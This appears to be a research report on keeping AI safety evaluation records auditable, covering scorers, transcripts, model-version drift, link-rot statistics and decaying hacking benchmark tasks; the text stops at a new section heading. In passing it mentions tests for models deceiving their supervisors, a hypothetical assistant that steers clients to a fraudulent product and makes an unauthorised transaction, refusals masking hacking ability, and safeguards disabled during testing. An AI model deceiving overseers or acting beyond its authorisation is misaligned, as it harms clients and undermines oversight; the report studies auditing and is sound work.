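# Keeping AI safety evaluation evidence available for later audits and regulators

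## What a later auditor needs from a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation is a test, or more often a batch of tests, for dangerous abilities or behaviour in an AI model, such as breaking into computers, helping someone make a pathogen, or deceiving the people who supervise it. The developer, a government institute or a hired firm may run the tests. Developers cite the results when they decide to release a model and when they assure governments and customers that the release is safe enough.

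People continue to rely on a safety evaluation's assurances after the test ends. An auditor may want to check a score two years after publication, following an accident or during a lawsuit. By then, the web page may have moved, the test questions may have changed and the developer may have switched the model off. How much the auditor can still check depends on the evaluation record, meaning everything kept from the test: tasks, settings, the model's identity, logs, scores and the report.

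Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is a typical example of the claims a later auditor would need to check. Google defines "critical capability levels" as levels of ability at which a model without countermeasures may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In Google's cyberattack tests, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one version and 0 of 13 end to end in the next. Google concludes that the model triggered an early warning but did not reach the critical level.

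As a simpler example, suppose a developer reports that its model solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks and is therefore below the developer's own danger limit. (Thirty would be a weak score in 2026. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Anthropic's Mythos has completed every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking tasks, and OpenAI has announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a newer model.) Checking the developer's claim takes a good deal of material.

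### The parts of the test

An auditor first needs the tasks. Hacking tests often use "capture the flag" challenges, in which the tester hides a secret string, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable machine, and the model proves it got in by submitting the string. The guide to Inspect, testing software published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes one such test. The model works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. It has a command line inside an isolated container (a packaged copy of a small computer system) and may submit up to three answers. It passes if a submitted answer contains the flag.

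Even this small set-up has several parts that can vary separately. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the benchmark (tasks and solutions), the model, the scaffold (the tools, prompts and feedback loop around the model) and the harness (which hosts the container, tracks the model's calls and handles the grading). A result of thirty solved tasks also means something different if the model had three attempts per task rather than one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a joint document of nine countries and the European Union from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators to document the randomness of the model's sampling, its reasoning effort and the company that served it, since two hosts may serve the same model with materially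 different capabilities. Evaluators should also document whether the safeguards (technical measures that stop a model from giving harmful help) were on, because a hacking score measures something different with them on than with them off.

Evaluators can easily misdescribe a test environment without meaning to. OpenAI has reported on two incidents during outside cyber tests of its models. In one, UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. In the other, the testing firm Irregular meant to keep the models off the internet, but a configuration mistake gave them access. A later reader who relied on the written plan for Irregular's test would have been wrong about the conditions, so the record has to show how the environment was actually configured during the test.

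An auditor also needs details of the scorer, which is the program, model or person that turns an output into a score. Checking an output against a flag is simple. When answers are open-ended, evaluators often use a second language model as a judge. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* says that in this case "the grader is the measurement instrument", so the record should include the judge's version and instructions as well as those of the model under test.

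The transcript is the full log of what the model was given, what it produced and which tools it used in one run. Without transcripts, an auditor can't check how the model passed 30 tasks or why it failed the other 70. Kirgis and colleagues document agents that found the solutions to hacking challenges in blog posts, which inflates a score, and models that were marked as failing because they refused a task, which deflates one. Refusals are the greater worry when the score is used to claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. If 40 of the 70 failures were refusals, the test measured the model's willingness to do those 40 tasks, not its ability, and the model may be much better at hacking when a user persuades it not to refuse.

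Finally, an auditor needs the dated text of the published report and of the danger threshold it cites. For example, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off Google's early warning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google then revised its framework in September 2025 and judged under the new version that Gemini 3 Pro had not set off that warning, although the newer model scored significantly higher on one of the biology benchmarks. Google says the revised framework is better calibrated to real-world harm, which may well be right, but nobody can assess that claim without both versions.

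### Inspecting, rescoring and rerunning

Four kinds of people are likely to re-examine the 30-of-100 claim, each with different questions. A regulator will want any documents the law lets it demand, and will ask whether the system now on sale is the one the developer tested. The parties to a lawsuit are more likely to argue about whether the developer had good grounds for the claim when it published it, and whether anyone has altered the files since. An incident investigator will want to know whether the test missed an ability that the model later used. A researcher trying to replicate the result will mostly want to see whether they get 30 again.

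An auditor can do much of this work without access to the model. Inspecting a record means reading what the evaluators did, and rescoring means applying the old scorer or a better one to saved outputs. Only rerunning the evaluation, where the model attempts the tasks again, needs a working copy of nearly everything used in the original.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) lists four kinds of material for inspection: the task with its rules on permitted resources, the trace of the agent's actions, the final output, and the score record with the grader's message. The record of each tool call includes the command, the files or web addresses it accessed, and a pointer to the raw log, so a second reader can follow the first reader's reasoning back to the same line of that log.

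*AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, describes a case of rescoring. Its makers had a second scorer written from the task descriptions and compared it with the original on the recorded end states, without rerunning any episodes. This was possible only because the end states had been kept. The comparison found errors in both scorers. The second had misread the description in nine instances, and the original had been more lenient than the description allowed for three values. The check was not fully independent, because the second scorer was written by an AI coding assistant that had helped build the original scorers and had already seen some of the pass counts.

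Rescoring a saved log can require files and models outside the log. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that Inspect can apply any scorer to a saved log without the expense of rerunning the model. By default, however, the command runs the task file and scorers listed in the log and uses the model endpoint recorded there (the network address and model name through which users reach a hosted model), according to UK AISI's *inspect score*. If the provider has retired the judge model that did the grading, the evaluator can still rescore, but with a different judge.

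Rerunning an evaluation is the hardest thing for a later auditor to do. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) says that two scores are comparable only if the evaluators fix and disclose the operating-system image, the application versions and the scaffold's software packages. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates two levels of record-keeping. A manifest lists the model's identity, the environment, the configuration, the scoring rules and links to the files, which is enough for an audit or an ordinary rerun. A replay bundle adds the prompts, the outputs, the random states, the traces of how the server batched and routed requests, and an image of the environment, which together allow the closest attempt at an exact replay. If an evaluator keeps only the manifest and its links stop working, the auditor will have a description of the evaluation but not its outputs.

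For the 30-of-100 claim, the needs come out roughly as follows.

| What the claim depends on | To inspect | To rescore | To rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Its exact identity | Its exact identity | The model itself, in working order |
| Settings and safeguards | Values used, including attempts per task | Attempts per task | The same values, and a host that still accepts them |
| Scaffold | Prompts and code | Nothing | Prompts, code and the packages they use |
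| The 100 tasks | Text, and the rule for choosing them | Flags and pass conditions | Complete task files |
| Environment | Description, and logs of what actually ran | Saved end states, if the score rests on them | Container images, target machines, the same network access |
| Scorer | Code or judge instructions, with version | The original or a replacement | The original |
| Transcripts | All of them | At least the final answers | Useful for comparison |
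| Report and danger limit | Dated copies of both | The published scores | The published scores |

Other organizations usually host several of these things. The model may run on a cloud company's servers, the container images and software packages may come from separate public registries, the tasks may come from a code repository or dataset host, and the judge model may come from a rival developer. Some tasks may also use live websites. Any of these parties can change or remove its piece without knowing that a safety claim depends on it.

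Even the written documentation of evaluations is often incomplete. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small pilot audit, scored well-known benchmark papers on how fully they described their own evaluations. The mean was 0.38 out of 1 for agent benchmarks and 0.66 for classical ones. None of the agent benchmark papers fully specified the harness, mainly because they cited repository tags, which the owner can move, instead of images with a fixed identity. The audit covered only papers that introduce benchmarks, and a developer's internal safety tests may be better or worse documented. Outside evaluators do use public benchmarks, though, and inherit any gaps in their specifications. A common format would only partly help. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes one that records who ran a test and marks unknown settings as missing, but it leaves item-level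 data optional, so a valid entry may contain nothing an auditor can rescore.

### When a link or a name no longer leads to the same thing

The simplest kind of loss happens when a web link stops leading to what was cited. *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014), a study of links in scientific articles, uses the standard term "reference rot" for this and divides it into two kinds. Link rot means that the address returns an error or no page at all. Content drift means that the address still works but shows something other than what the author cited. If the developer's report links to the 100 tasks and the reader gets "404 Not Found", that is link rot. If the reader gets a revised set with twenty of the original tasks missing, that is content drift, which is arguably worse because no error message warns the reader.

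The definitions for journal articles also apply directly to safety reports, but they cover references to pages, and the most important reference in a safety report is to a model. For models, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) defines a claim as bound if a later party can use the identifier to recover the exact system that the evaluators tested. Formally, a resolution $r$ maps an identifier $i$ to a system configuration, or to nothing, written $\bot$. The resolution is stable over a context $C$, such as a period, a country or a group of users, if $i$ leads to the same configuration every time anyone looks it up within $C$. A claim about the system called $i$ is bound in $C$ if the resolution is stable there and $r(i) \neq \bot$. Otherwise it is unbound.

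In ordinary software security, it is usually possible to identify the exact product a claim is about without extra work. A record in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, the public register of known security flaws, specifies which versions of a product a flaw affects, and a published version does not change. An audit of a device's built-in software cites a hash, a short string that anyone can compute from the file and that changes if even one character of the file does. An outsider can use either identifier to check whether they have the same product, though neither makes the product secure.

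The name of a hosted model identifies the tested system much less precisely. A request sent to that name goes to whatever combination of weights, hidden instructions, misuse classifiers, settings, hardware and serving software the provider is running at that moment, and providers change these layers on their own schedules. Even when a provider says a dated version, called a snapshot, will stay fixed, outsiders cannot verify that it has, and Ristea and Mavroudis's measurements of OpenAI's endpoints suggest that the systems behind dated names also change.

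A claim can be true and still be impossible to check. Suppose a report says that a named model solved 30 of 100 tasks. This claim asserts both that some configuration solved 30 tasks and that the name in the report leads to that configuration. Even if the first assertion is true, a researcher who sends the same tasks to the same name a year later might see the model solve 55. She can't tell whether the developer was wrong, she ran the test differently, or the system changed. A second result of 30 wouldn't settle much either, because a different configuration could reach the same total.

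The context can be a group of users, so a claim may also be bound for some people and unbound for others. For example, staff who can load the old weights and classifiers can recover the tested system, but an outside regulator without that access cannot. If the weights are openly published, a hash identifies which files the evaluators used, but not which settings they chose or what a hosting company may have changed.

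Sometimes the gap already exists at publication. Google discloses that outside safety testers and its own chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests used "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. It adds that the final version showed no material change in capability, which readers have to take on trust. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) warns against assuming that results carry over between versions because they share a product name. It suggests recording five things for every result: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. By that standard, "below the danger limit" is a further inference from the 30, about real attackers and real targets, and needs its own evidence.

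### When the system is gone

The problem is most acute after an incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can collect its logs, prompts, stored documents and records of tool use. The model's provider can also examine the weights and training data. The regulator has the reported outputs and whatever the firm and provider hand over, and by the time it tests the model, the provider has already updated it.

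Investigators can copy a seized hard disk and re-examine the copy for years, but they often cannot copy a hosted model, and the provider may update or retire it without notice between the incident and the investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "preservation" to mean keeping evidence in a state whose integrity one can demonstrate, together with a chain of custody, the documented history of who held the evidence and what they did with it. This works for fixed files such as weights, which the holder can hash and sign. An outside regulator can preserve only transcripts, timestamps and the version name that the service reported.

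The paper also ranks the evidence by how fast it disappears. The contents of the processor's memory are lost first, within or between requests, followed by the full text the model had before it when it answered. Weights and training data last longest. The provider usually holds the durable evidence that could best explain a failure, while the party that was harmed has to rely on evidence that disappears unless somebody was already logging it. The paper argues that attestation of the model version is missing. This would be a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model and configuration that produced it.

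Ristea and Mavroudis's position paper proposes a procedure that nobody has yet tried on a body of real investigations, but the situation the paper describes has occurred. After reports in late December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, the European Commission opened proceedings and American state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis say it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

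Unlike people who respond to an accident, people who run a planned evaluation know in advance that they will want the evidence. They can log the full text that the model received, the tool calls and the state of the environment while the test is running. They have to choose to save some of this, because Inspect by default limits storage by saving the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any errors, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. With complete transcripts, an investigator can establish whether the model really solved 30 tasks, even if the model no longer exists. Only the provider can show whether the same model later did the damage, and only if it kept the weights and a record of what it was serving on the day of the damage.

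## Counts of dead and changed links in court opinions and journals

Link rot is the easiest of these losses to count because anyone can test whether a web link still works. Lawyers and librarians have been counting it for more than twenty years. Their results vary widely, even for the same documents, and much of the variation comes from different definitions of a working link.

### Links in court opinions

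The US Supreme Court first cited a web page in 1996. *Something Rotten in the State of Legal Citation* (Liebler and Liebert, 2013) examined the web citations in the Court's opinions from then until the 2009–10 term. It found 430 links in 144 cases, and 29% of the links were invalid.

A Harvard team got a much worse result for the same court. Time reported that Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor, and Kendra Albert, a law student, worked from 555 links and found that about half no longer led to the cited material. The team extracted the links in June 2013. A program requested each address and recorded the three-digit status code, which is 200 when a request succeeds. Research assistants then opened all 353 links that had returned a 200 and compared each page with what the opinion cited it for.

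By status code alone, 202 of the 555 links (36%) were dead. Another 76 (14%) opened a page without the cited material. Opening and reading the pages therefore accounts for as much as 14 points of the 21-percentage-point difference between the two studies. The rest probably comes from the later date and the two extra court terms in the Harvard sample. Only five of the 76 links led to updated content, while 32 redirected to the site's home page and 29 led to error pages that the server had wrongly labelled a success.

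The best-known of these links is in Justice Samuel Alito's opinion in a 2011 case about violent video games. The page he cited disappeared, and someone, apparently a new owner of the address, posted a message there that began "Aren't you glad you didn't cite to this Web page". A status check would count that link as working. The same thing could happen to a link in a safety report. If the address for a set of test tasks lapses, whoever takes it over can post a different set there.

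The U.S. Supreme Court now tries to save a PDF of the online material it cites, according to its *Online Sources Cited in Opinions*. The Court's clerk also keeps paper copies, but Liebler and Liebert note that readers have to go to Washington, or later to the National Archives, to use them. The North Carolina Bar Association (2025) was still using the Harvard figures to warn lawyers about link rot, although those figures describe links as they stood in 2013.

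The bar association also repeats the team's figure of more than 70% loss for law journals, which looks too high. The team collected about 13,700 footnote links from three Harvard journals in September 2012 and checked a sample by hand. It sampled each status code separately, so links with errors made up a larger share of the sample than of the journals' links. In the *Harvard Law Review*, 67% of all links returned a page. An assistant opened some of those pages and found the cited material on 68% of them. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 45% of links intact, or a loss of 55%. The same calculation gives losses of 57% and 62% for the other two journals. These losses are still higher than the Supreme Court's 50%, but by 5 to 12 percentage points rather than more than 20.

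### Journals, newspapers and the wider web

In a much larger study, Klein and colleagues examined over a million web references from science, technology and medicine articles published between 1997 and 2012. They tested whether each address still responded and whether a web archive held a copy made within 14 days of the article's publication. By their criteria, one in five articles suffered from reference rot, as did seven in ten of the articles that cited the web. These are shares of articles, not links, so they can't be compared directly with the court figures.

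Content drift is harder to measure because the researcher has to know what the page looked like when the author cited it. For *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016), Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues reused the same references and searched 19 web archives for two copies of each page, one from just before the article's publication and one from just after. If the two copies nearly matched, they assumed that the author had seen that version. About 30% of the references passed this test, and of those, more than 75% had changed on the live web.

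That figure includes changes of very different importance. Jones and colleagues give the examples of a neutrino observatory's home page, which changed completely in about three months, and a data table at the University of Hawaii, which stayed the same for 19 years. Their method scores how similar two texts are, so it can't show whether the particular fact an author relied on is still there. The results for doctoral theses are somewhat better. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) summarises a study that found 23% link rot and about 50% drift in them.

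A more recent study, *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026), tested whether cited pages still support the claims attributed to them, with much more reassuring results. In October 2026, Zhang fetched 4,795 web pages that AI systems had cited in answers to experts' questions. A language model compared each claim with the passage saved in 2023 and with the current page. Among live, readable pages whose saved passage had supported the claim, 5.8% no longer supported it.

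Zhang also shows that a program that relies on status codes will report too few dead links and too many changed ones. Many sites now respond to programs with a robot check, a refusal or an empty frame, but send a success code (200). When Zhang treated all of these as real pages, apparent drift rose from 5.8% to 21.9%. By status code, 11.8% of the addresses were dead, but the share rose to 16.0% once Zhang added error pages and substitute pages that came with a 200. The 5.8% drift figure is itself limited, because only 40.5% of the claim-and-source pairs had a live page that Zhang could use.

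Counts of dead links in newspapers and on the general web mostly rely on error codes, so they are probably too low. In a 2021 study cited by the North Carolina Bar Association, Zittrain and two colleagues found that a quarter of more than 2.2 million links in the *New York Times* from 1996 to mid-2019 were broken. The share was 72% for links from 1998, according to the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten*. The same article reports the Pew Research Center's 2024 finding that 38% of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later, as were about a quarter of all pages sampled across the decade. It also describes a study in which about 65% of 27.3 million addresses from 1996 to 2021 were dead in 2023.

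### Software and data behind research papers

AI evaluations are more like research software than court opinions, since evaluations and research software both depend on code and datasets that their authors post online. In *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) read 2,196 papers from four leading conferences. They found 1,487 that linked to an "artefact", meaning code, data or other material outside the paper, and opened each link by hand. Overall, 9.4% were unavailable. The share was 4.8% for papers from 2022 and 29.8% for papers from 2017.

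Loss rates varied widely by host. Of the artefacts on temporary drives such as Dropbox or Google Drive, 32.6% were lost, compared with 11.8% on personal home pages, 7.1% on archiving platforms such as Zenodo, and 6.4% on GitHub, the most popular site for sharing code. Surprisingly, the archives did no better than GitHub, even though most of the Zenodo deposits were recent. Zenodo's share of artefacts rose from nothing in 2017 to 16% in 2022.

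GitHub's low figure covers only link rot, however. An ordinary GitHub link opens the newest version of the files, and authors changed 55% to 62% of the GitHub artefacts after the conference, depending on the conference. Many of those changes were presumably harmless fixes, but test tasks that a safety report links to this way are open to content drift.

Larger automated counts give losses of the same order. Cao, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise of Open Science*, requested the data and code links in 1.06 million physics, mathematics and computer science papers uploaded to the arXiv preprint server between 2011 and 2021. In August 2022, 83.1% of the data links and 86.6% of the links to code and other methods returned HTTP status 200 (success). *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) estimates that arXiv papers contain four to six million links to open data and software, and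 projects that 0.8 to 1.2 million of them will probably stop working within three to five years.

### How long five links last

Suppose a safety claim depends on five links: to the tasks, the scaffold, the environment image, the scorer and the danger threshold. An auditor arrives ten years later and needs all of them. Liu and colleagues' oldest papers allow a rough estimate of her chances. Their check must have taken place between the 2022 conferences and the study's publication in 2024, so the artefacts from 2017 were between five and seven years old. Take six years and a loss of 30%. If the same share of the surviving links fails every year, the yearly survival rate $s$ follows from

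$$s^6 = 0.70, \qquad s = 0.70^{1/6} \approx 0.942,$$

which means that roughly 6% fail each year. After ten years, a share of $s^{10} \approx 0.55$ is left, a loss of 45%. If the five links fail independently of each other, the chance that all five still work is

$$0.55^5 \approx 0.05.$$

The auditor would have about a 5% chance of finding everything. That chance would be 3% with a check after five years and 8% with a check after seven.

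The calculation assumes a constant rate of loss, which doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' data well. At 6% a year, about 21% of the artefacts from 2019 should have been gone, but the team found that only 5.2% were. The share of artefacts hosted on personal or institutional sites or temporary drives also fell from 56% in 2017 to 20% in 2022, so part of what looks like ageing is probably due to poor choices of host in 2017.

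Ryan, Allen and Teuben (2019), in *Availability of Hyperlinked Resources in Astrophysics Papers*, avoided this problem by testing the same links twice. They took 2,528 links from papers that one astronomy journal published in 2015, excluding links to nine large sites they knew to be reliable. In autumn 2017, 10.6% failed every test, and a year later 12.7% did. Losses averaged about five percentage points a year before the first round of tests and about two in the year after it, and the team concluded that the rate does not seem constant. Some links may have been bad from the start, which would exaggerate the early losses. Klein and colleagues mention a study that found dead links in medical articles two days after publication.

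Other studies disagree about how link failure relates to age. Librarians in the Chesapeake Project, whose results Liebler and Liebert reproduce, checked the same 579 online legal documents every year and found 8.3% of the links dead in 2008 and 37.7% in 2012. In successive years after the first check, 7%, 16%, 4% and 10% of the surviving links failed, so the failure rate did not decline steadily. Liebler and Liebert found no clear relation between a link's age and whether it worked. By contrast, *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* reports a strong relation among 4,387 links and a half-life of ten years, or a loss of about 7% of surviving links a year.

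*Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) summarises two more studies. Wallace Koehler followed a random set of web addresses and found that about 67% were lost in four years, after which the rest settled into a "steady state". Diomidis Spinellis found that 41% of the links in two computing periodicals were unavailable after seven years. The comparison below converts the results to a constant yearly loss.

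| Links | Share lost | Years | Equivalent yearly loss | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random web pages (Koehler) | 67% | 4 | 24% | *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* |
| Online legal documents (Chesapeake) | 37.7% | about 5 | 9% | Liebler and Liebert |
| Computing articles (Spinellis) | 41% | 7 | 7% | *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* |
| Software artefacts from 2017 | 29.8% | about 6 | 6% | Liu and colleagues |
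| Web pages from 2013 (Pew) | 38% | 10 | 5% | Internet Archive |
| Astronomy links from 2015 | 12.7% | about 3 | 4% | Ryan and colleagues |

Excluding Koehler's random pages, the rates range from 4% to 9%, so 6% is a reasonable average for material someone thought worth citing or keeping, but a poor estimate for any particular year.

The assumption that links fail independently is even weaker. Ryan and colleagues also tested links from a second astronomy journal. Across the two journals, 772 links each failed with the same error every time, and for 269 of them (35%) the error was a failed lookup of the site's name. When a site's name stops working, every link to that site fails. Cao and colleagues add that data and code links are increasingly concentrated on a few sites such as GitHub, so shared failures may matter more now than they used to.

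If all five of the auditor's links were on one server and failed together, her chance of finding everything would be about 55%, the same as for a single link. If three were on one server and the other two on separate ones, it would be about 17%. The 5% figure is therefore the low end of the range for a given rate of loss. Keeping everything in one place makes it more likely that the whole set survives, but one closed account can then remove all of it.

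### From court footnotes to safety reports

None of these studies sampled system cards, the reports in which AI developers describe their tests of a new model, so none gives a loss rate for safety evaluations. The software figures are probably the best starting point. They suggest that around 5% of recent work on GitHub or a research archive is lost in the first few years, far below the 50% for Supreme Court opinions. Content drift is likely to be a bigger problem than loss, because authors often revise code after publication.

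A broken link can also do more damage in a safety report than in a court opinion. Most web citations in judicial opinions appear in footnotes or in dissents and concurrences, according to the ABA Journal's *'Link rot' is degrading legal research and case cites*. A reader who can't open one still has the court's reasoning, but an auditor loses part of the evidence for a score when the link to the test tasks breaks.

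The material behind a dead link may still be available. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* describes a study of computer science papers in which between 23% and 53% of the links were invalid. After a partly manual search for the missing pages, only 3% remained inaccessible. Liebler and Liebert found 68% of their invalid Supreme Court links in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved pages. The Internet Archive reports that including its saved copies reduces the inaccessible share of Pew's sample of 5.4 million addresses from about one in four to one in ten.

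Web archives would probably help less with safety evaluations. The Internet Archive says that login pages, paywalls, robot blocking and script-heavy pages limit what it can save, so it can't save dangerous test questions that evaluators keep behind a login. Even a perfect copy preserves only the web page, which for a hacking test might include the description of a challenge but not its target machine.

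## Challenge servers and web tasks that stop working

The target machine in a hacking test often comes from a capture-the-flag contest, and the organisers have little reason to keep the machine online afterwards. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) traces these contests to the DEFCON hacker conference of 1993. In one common format, the organisers publish security puzzles, and teams earn points for each flag they submit. Some puzzles consist only of files, such as an encrypted message or a program to take apart. Others include a server that the team has to break into over the network.

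AI developers use these puzzles because they test whether a model can carry out an attack, not just answer questions about one. The model must use real tools over several steps, and a program can mark the result. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) cites evaluations by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that used public collections of them. Evidence about these collections therefore applies fairly directly to safety evaluations, although developers may better maintain the puzzles they write and host themselves.

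### Dead servers and missing files

To find out which hosting software contests use, Lee and colleagues went through the 192 online contests that the listing site CTFtime recorded for January to August 2025. They could classify only 119. For the other 73 (38%), the server had become inaccessible after the contest or the organisers had restricted access. The paper doesn't separate these two causes, so the share with inaccessible servers may be well below 38%. Still, the contests were at most about eight months old when the team consulted the list in September 2025.

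A benchmark that relies on a contest's own servers will lose tasks when those servers close. InterCode-CTF, published in 2023, consists of 100 puzzles from picoCTF, an educational site for high-school students, and some of them require a connection to picoCTF's machines. In *Cyber-Zero*, a project on training models to hack, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that dead picoCTF servers affected seven of the puzzles. They dropped those seven and two more that contained images, which their text-only models couldn't read, and ran the remaining 91.

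Shao and colleagues tried to avoid this dependence in NYU CTF Bench. They collected 568 puzzles from New York University's annual contest, checked by hand that 200 of them still worked, and supplied containers so that testers could run the target machines themselves. But Lee and colleagues later found that 26 of the 210 tasks they counted in the benchmark needed attention:

| Fault | Tasks | What Lee and colleagues did |
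|---|---|---|
| No Docker files, which set up the container | 9 | Rebuilt 6 |
| Links to internal networks or unavailable addresses | 7 | Rebuilt 4 or 5 |
| Essential files missing | 5 | Rebuilt none |
| Odd but apparently intended, such as fake flags | 5 | Left as they were |

The second row is uncertain because the paper reports five repairs but names only four. The team ran 180 tasks, which is the number left after removing all 26 in the table and four others it had used to develop its software. It apparently left out even the tasks it had repaired, but a reader can't tell from the paper alone which 180 tasks the scores cover.

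Zhuo and colleagues also went through NYU CTF Bench, starting from 200 tasks. They repaired two, gave up on eight and ran 192. Lee and colleagues rebuilt three of those eight (Rainbow-notes, Nervcenter and Textbook RSA), and their list of faults doesn't include four of the others. The teams may have started from different copies of the benchmark, and copying can cause faults. For example, Zhuo and colleagues found a wrong network name in a redistributed version of Cybench, and Cybench's makers confirmed that the original didn't have this error.

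### What seven lost tasks do to a score

Suppose that the developer's 100 hacking tasks lose seven, as InterCode-CTF did, and an auditor reruns the other 93. To compare her result with the developer's, she needs the original score on the same 93 tasks. If the developer kept only the total of 30, she can't work it out. The model may have solved all seven of the lost tasks or none of them, so the original score on the remaining tasks lies somewhere between

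$$\frac{30-7}{93} \approx 24.7\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{30}{93} \approx 32.3\%.$$

If her rerun gives 26 out of 93, or 28%, she can't tell whether the model did better or worse than before.

Tasks don't disappear at random. If they did, the original score would probably be near the middle of this range, since the model would have solved about two of the seven lost tasks on average. All seven tasks lost from InterCode-CTF needed a server, while puzzles that consisted only of files survived. In NYU CTF Bench, five of the eight tasks that Zhuo and colleagues couldn't fix were attacks on websites. The benchmark had only 19 such tasks, so it lost about a quarter of them, compared with three of the other 181. A model that is unusually good at attacking websites would therefore look weaker on the surviving tasks than on the full set.

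A task-by-task record removes the doubt. If it shows that the model solved two of the seven lost tasks, then the model originally solved 28 of the other 93, or 30.1%. The record has to identify each task clearly enough for the auditor to match the old list with the new one.

Transcripts can also reveal whether some servers were already down on the day of the original test. No model could have solved those tasks, so counting them as failures makes the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. If all seven servers were already down, the developer should have reported 32.3% (30 out of 93) instead of 30%.

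### Tasks on live websites

Tests of web agents (models that operate a browser) can lose many more tasks. Most of these tests measure general usefulness, such as whether an agent can find a hotel or a recipe. Safety evaluations that use live websites may also lose many tasks, but these loss rates don't apply to tests in a closed environment.

Mind2Web, published in 2023, contains 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of 650 tasks for *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that 47% were either invalid or had an outdated reference path, the recorded series of steps that leads to the goal. An agent may still be able to complete a task with an outdated path by another route. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks expired within a year. At that rate, about 23% would expire within two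 years, so outdated paths may explain much of the difference between that figure and the 47%. Even 12% a year is about twice the rate estimated above for links to research software.

Some tasks are unsuitable from the start because their answers keep changing. Sun, Shi and Chen (2025) built WebArxiv, a benchmark of tasks on the arXiv preprint server, by having GPT-4o expand hand-written examples into 1,000 candidates. They discarded 167 as expired, 225 as too similar to others and 98 that they couldn't annotate, leaving 510. The expired tasks included 62 of the 200 about finding papers but only 3 of the 100 about the site's rules and accounts. These figures measure how often a model writes tasks with changing answers, even for a fairly stable site, not how quickly good tasks stop working.

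A more recent case suggests that decay can be fast. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a contest based on WebRetriever, a benchmark of live-website tasks whose paper had appeared only in July 2026. Han developed the agent on 100 of the benchmark's public tasks and submitted the final version on 2 September. In 13 of the 100 tasks, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 20 years instead of 100. Han also couldn't reach 16 of the sites, though they may work from another network, so some people may be able to use a task that others can't. If the set lost 29 tasks in this way and the only remaining record of the results was the total of 30 tasks passed, the original score on the other 71 could be anywhere from 1.4% to 42.3%.

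### Different tasks under one name

Each evaluator has to decide how to handle tasks that stop working. WebVoyager, published in 2024, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, and its developers haven't actively maintained it. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in January 2024, and that many of these dates have passed. Evaluators usually replace them with later ones. Agent-E's developers added eight months to each date, but many other evaluators don't explain what they did. The choice of date affects a task's difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach it.

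Evaluators have also dropped or rewritten tasks. The makers of Browser Use removed 55 tasks as "impossible", although Akkil and colleagues judged many of these merely difficult. The makers of Skyvern made many tasks easier. For example, they lowered the required rating for a chocolate chip cookie recipe from five stars to 4.5. Three of the paper's authors helped to build Agent-E, a competitor of both products, but the number of tasks each evaluator ran is easy to check.

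The last column below shows the range of scores each agent could have had on all 643 tasks, from failing every dropped task to passing them all. The reasoning is the same as in the 93-task example.

| Agent | Tasks run | Reported success | Possible success on all 643 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, first version | 643 | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | 82% | 81.6% to 82.1% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 85.8% | 84.7% to 86.0% |
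| Browser Use | 588 | 89% | 81.4% to 89.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator | Not stated | 87% | Unknown |

The 55 dropped tasks could therefore account for all of Browser Use's lead over Skyvern. If anything, the ranges are too narrow, because they ignore the rewritten tasks. The evaluators also differed in how they graded answers, where they ran the agents and whether they counted a blocked or broken website as a failure.

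Akkil and colleagues tested Operator on their own revised list of 535 tasks, and it scored 68.6%, far below the 87% that OpenAI had reported. The revised list is harder because it leaves out many easy tasks and requires the agent to use a particular website for each task, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong.

### Ways to keep tasks working

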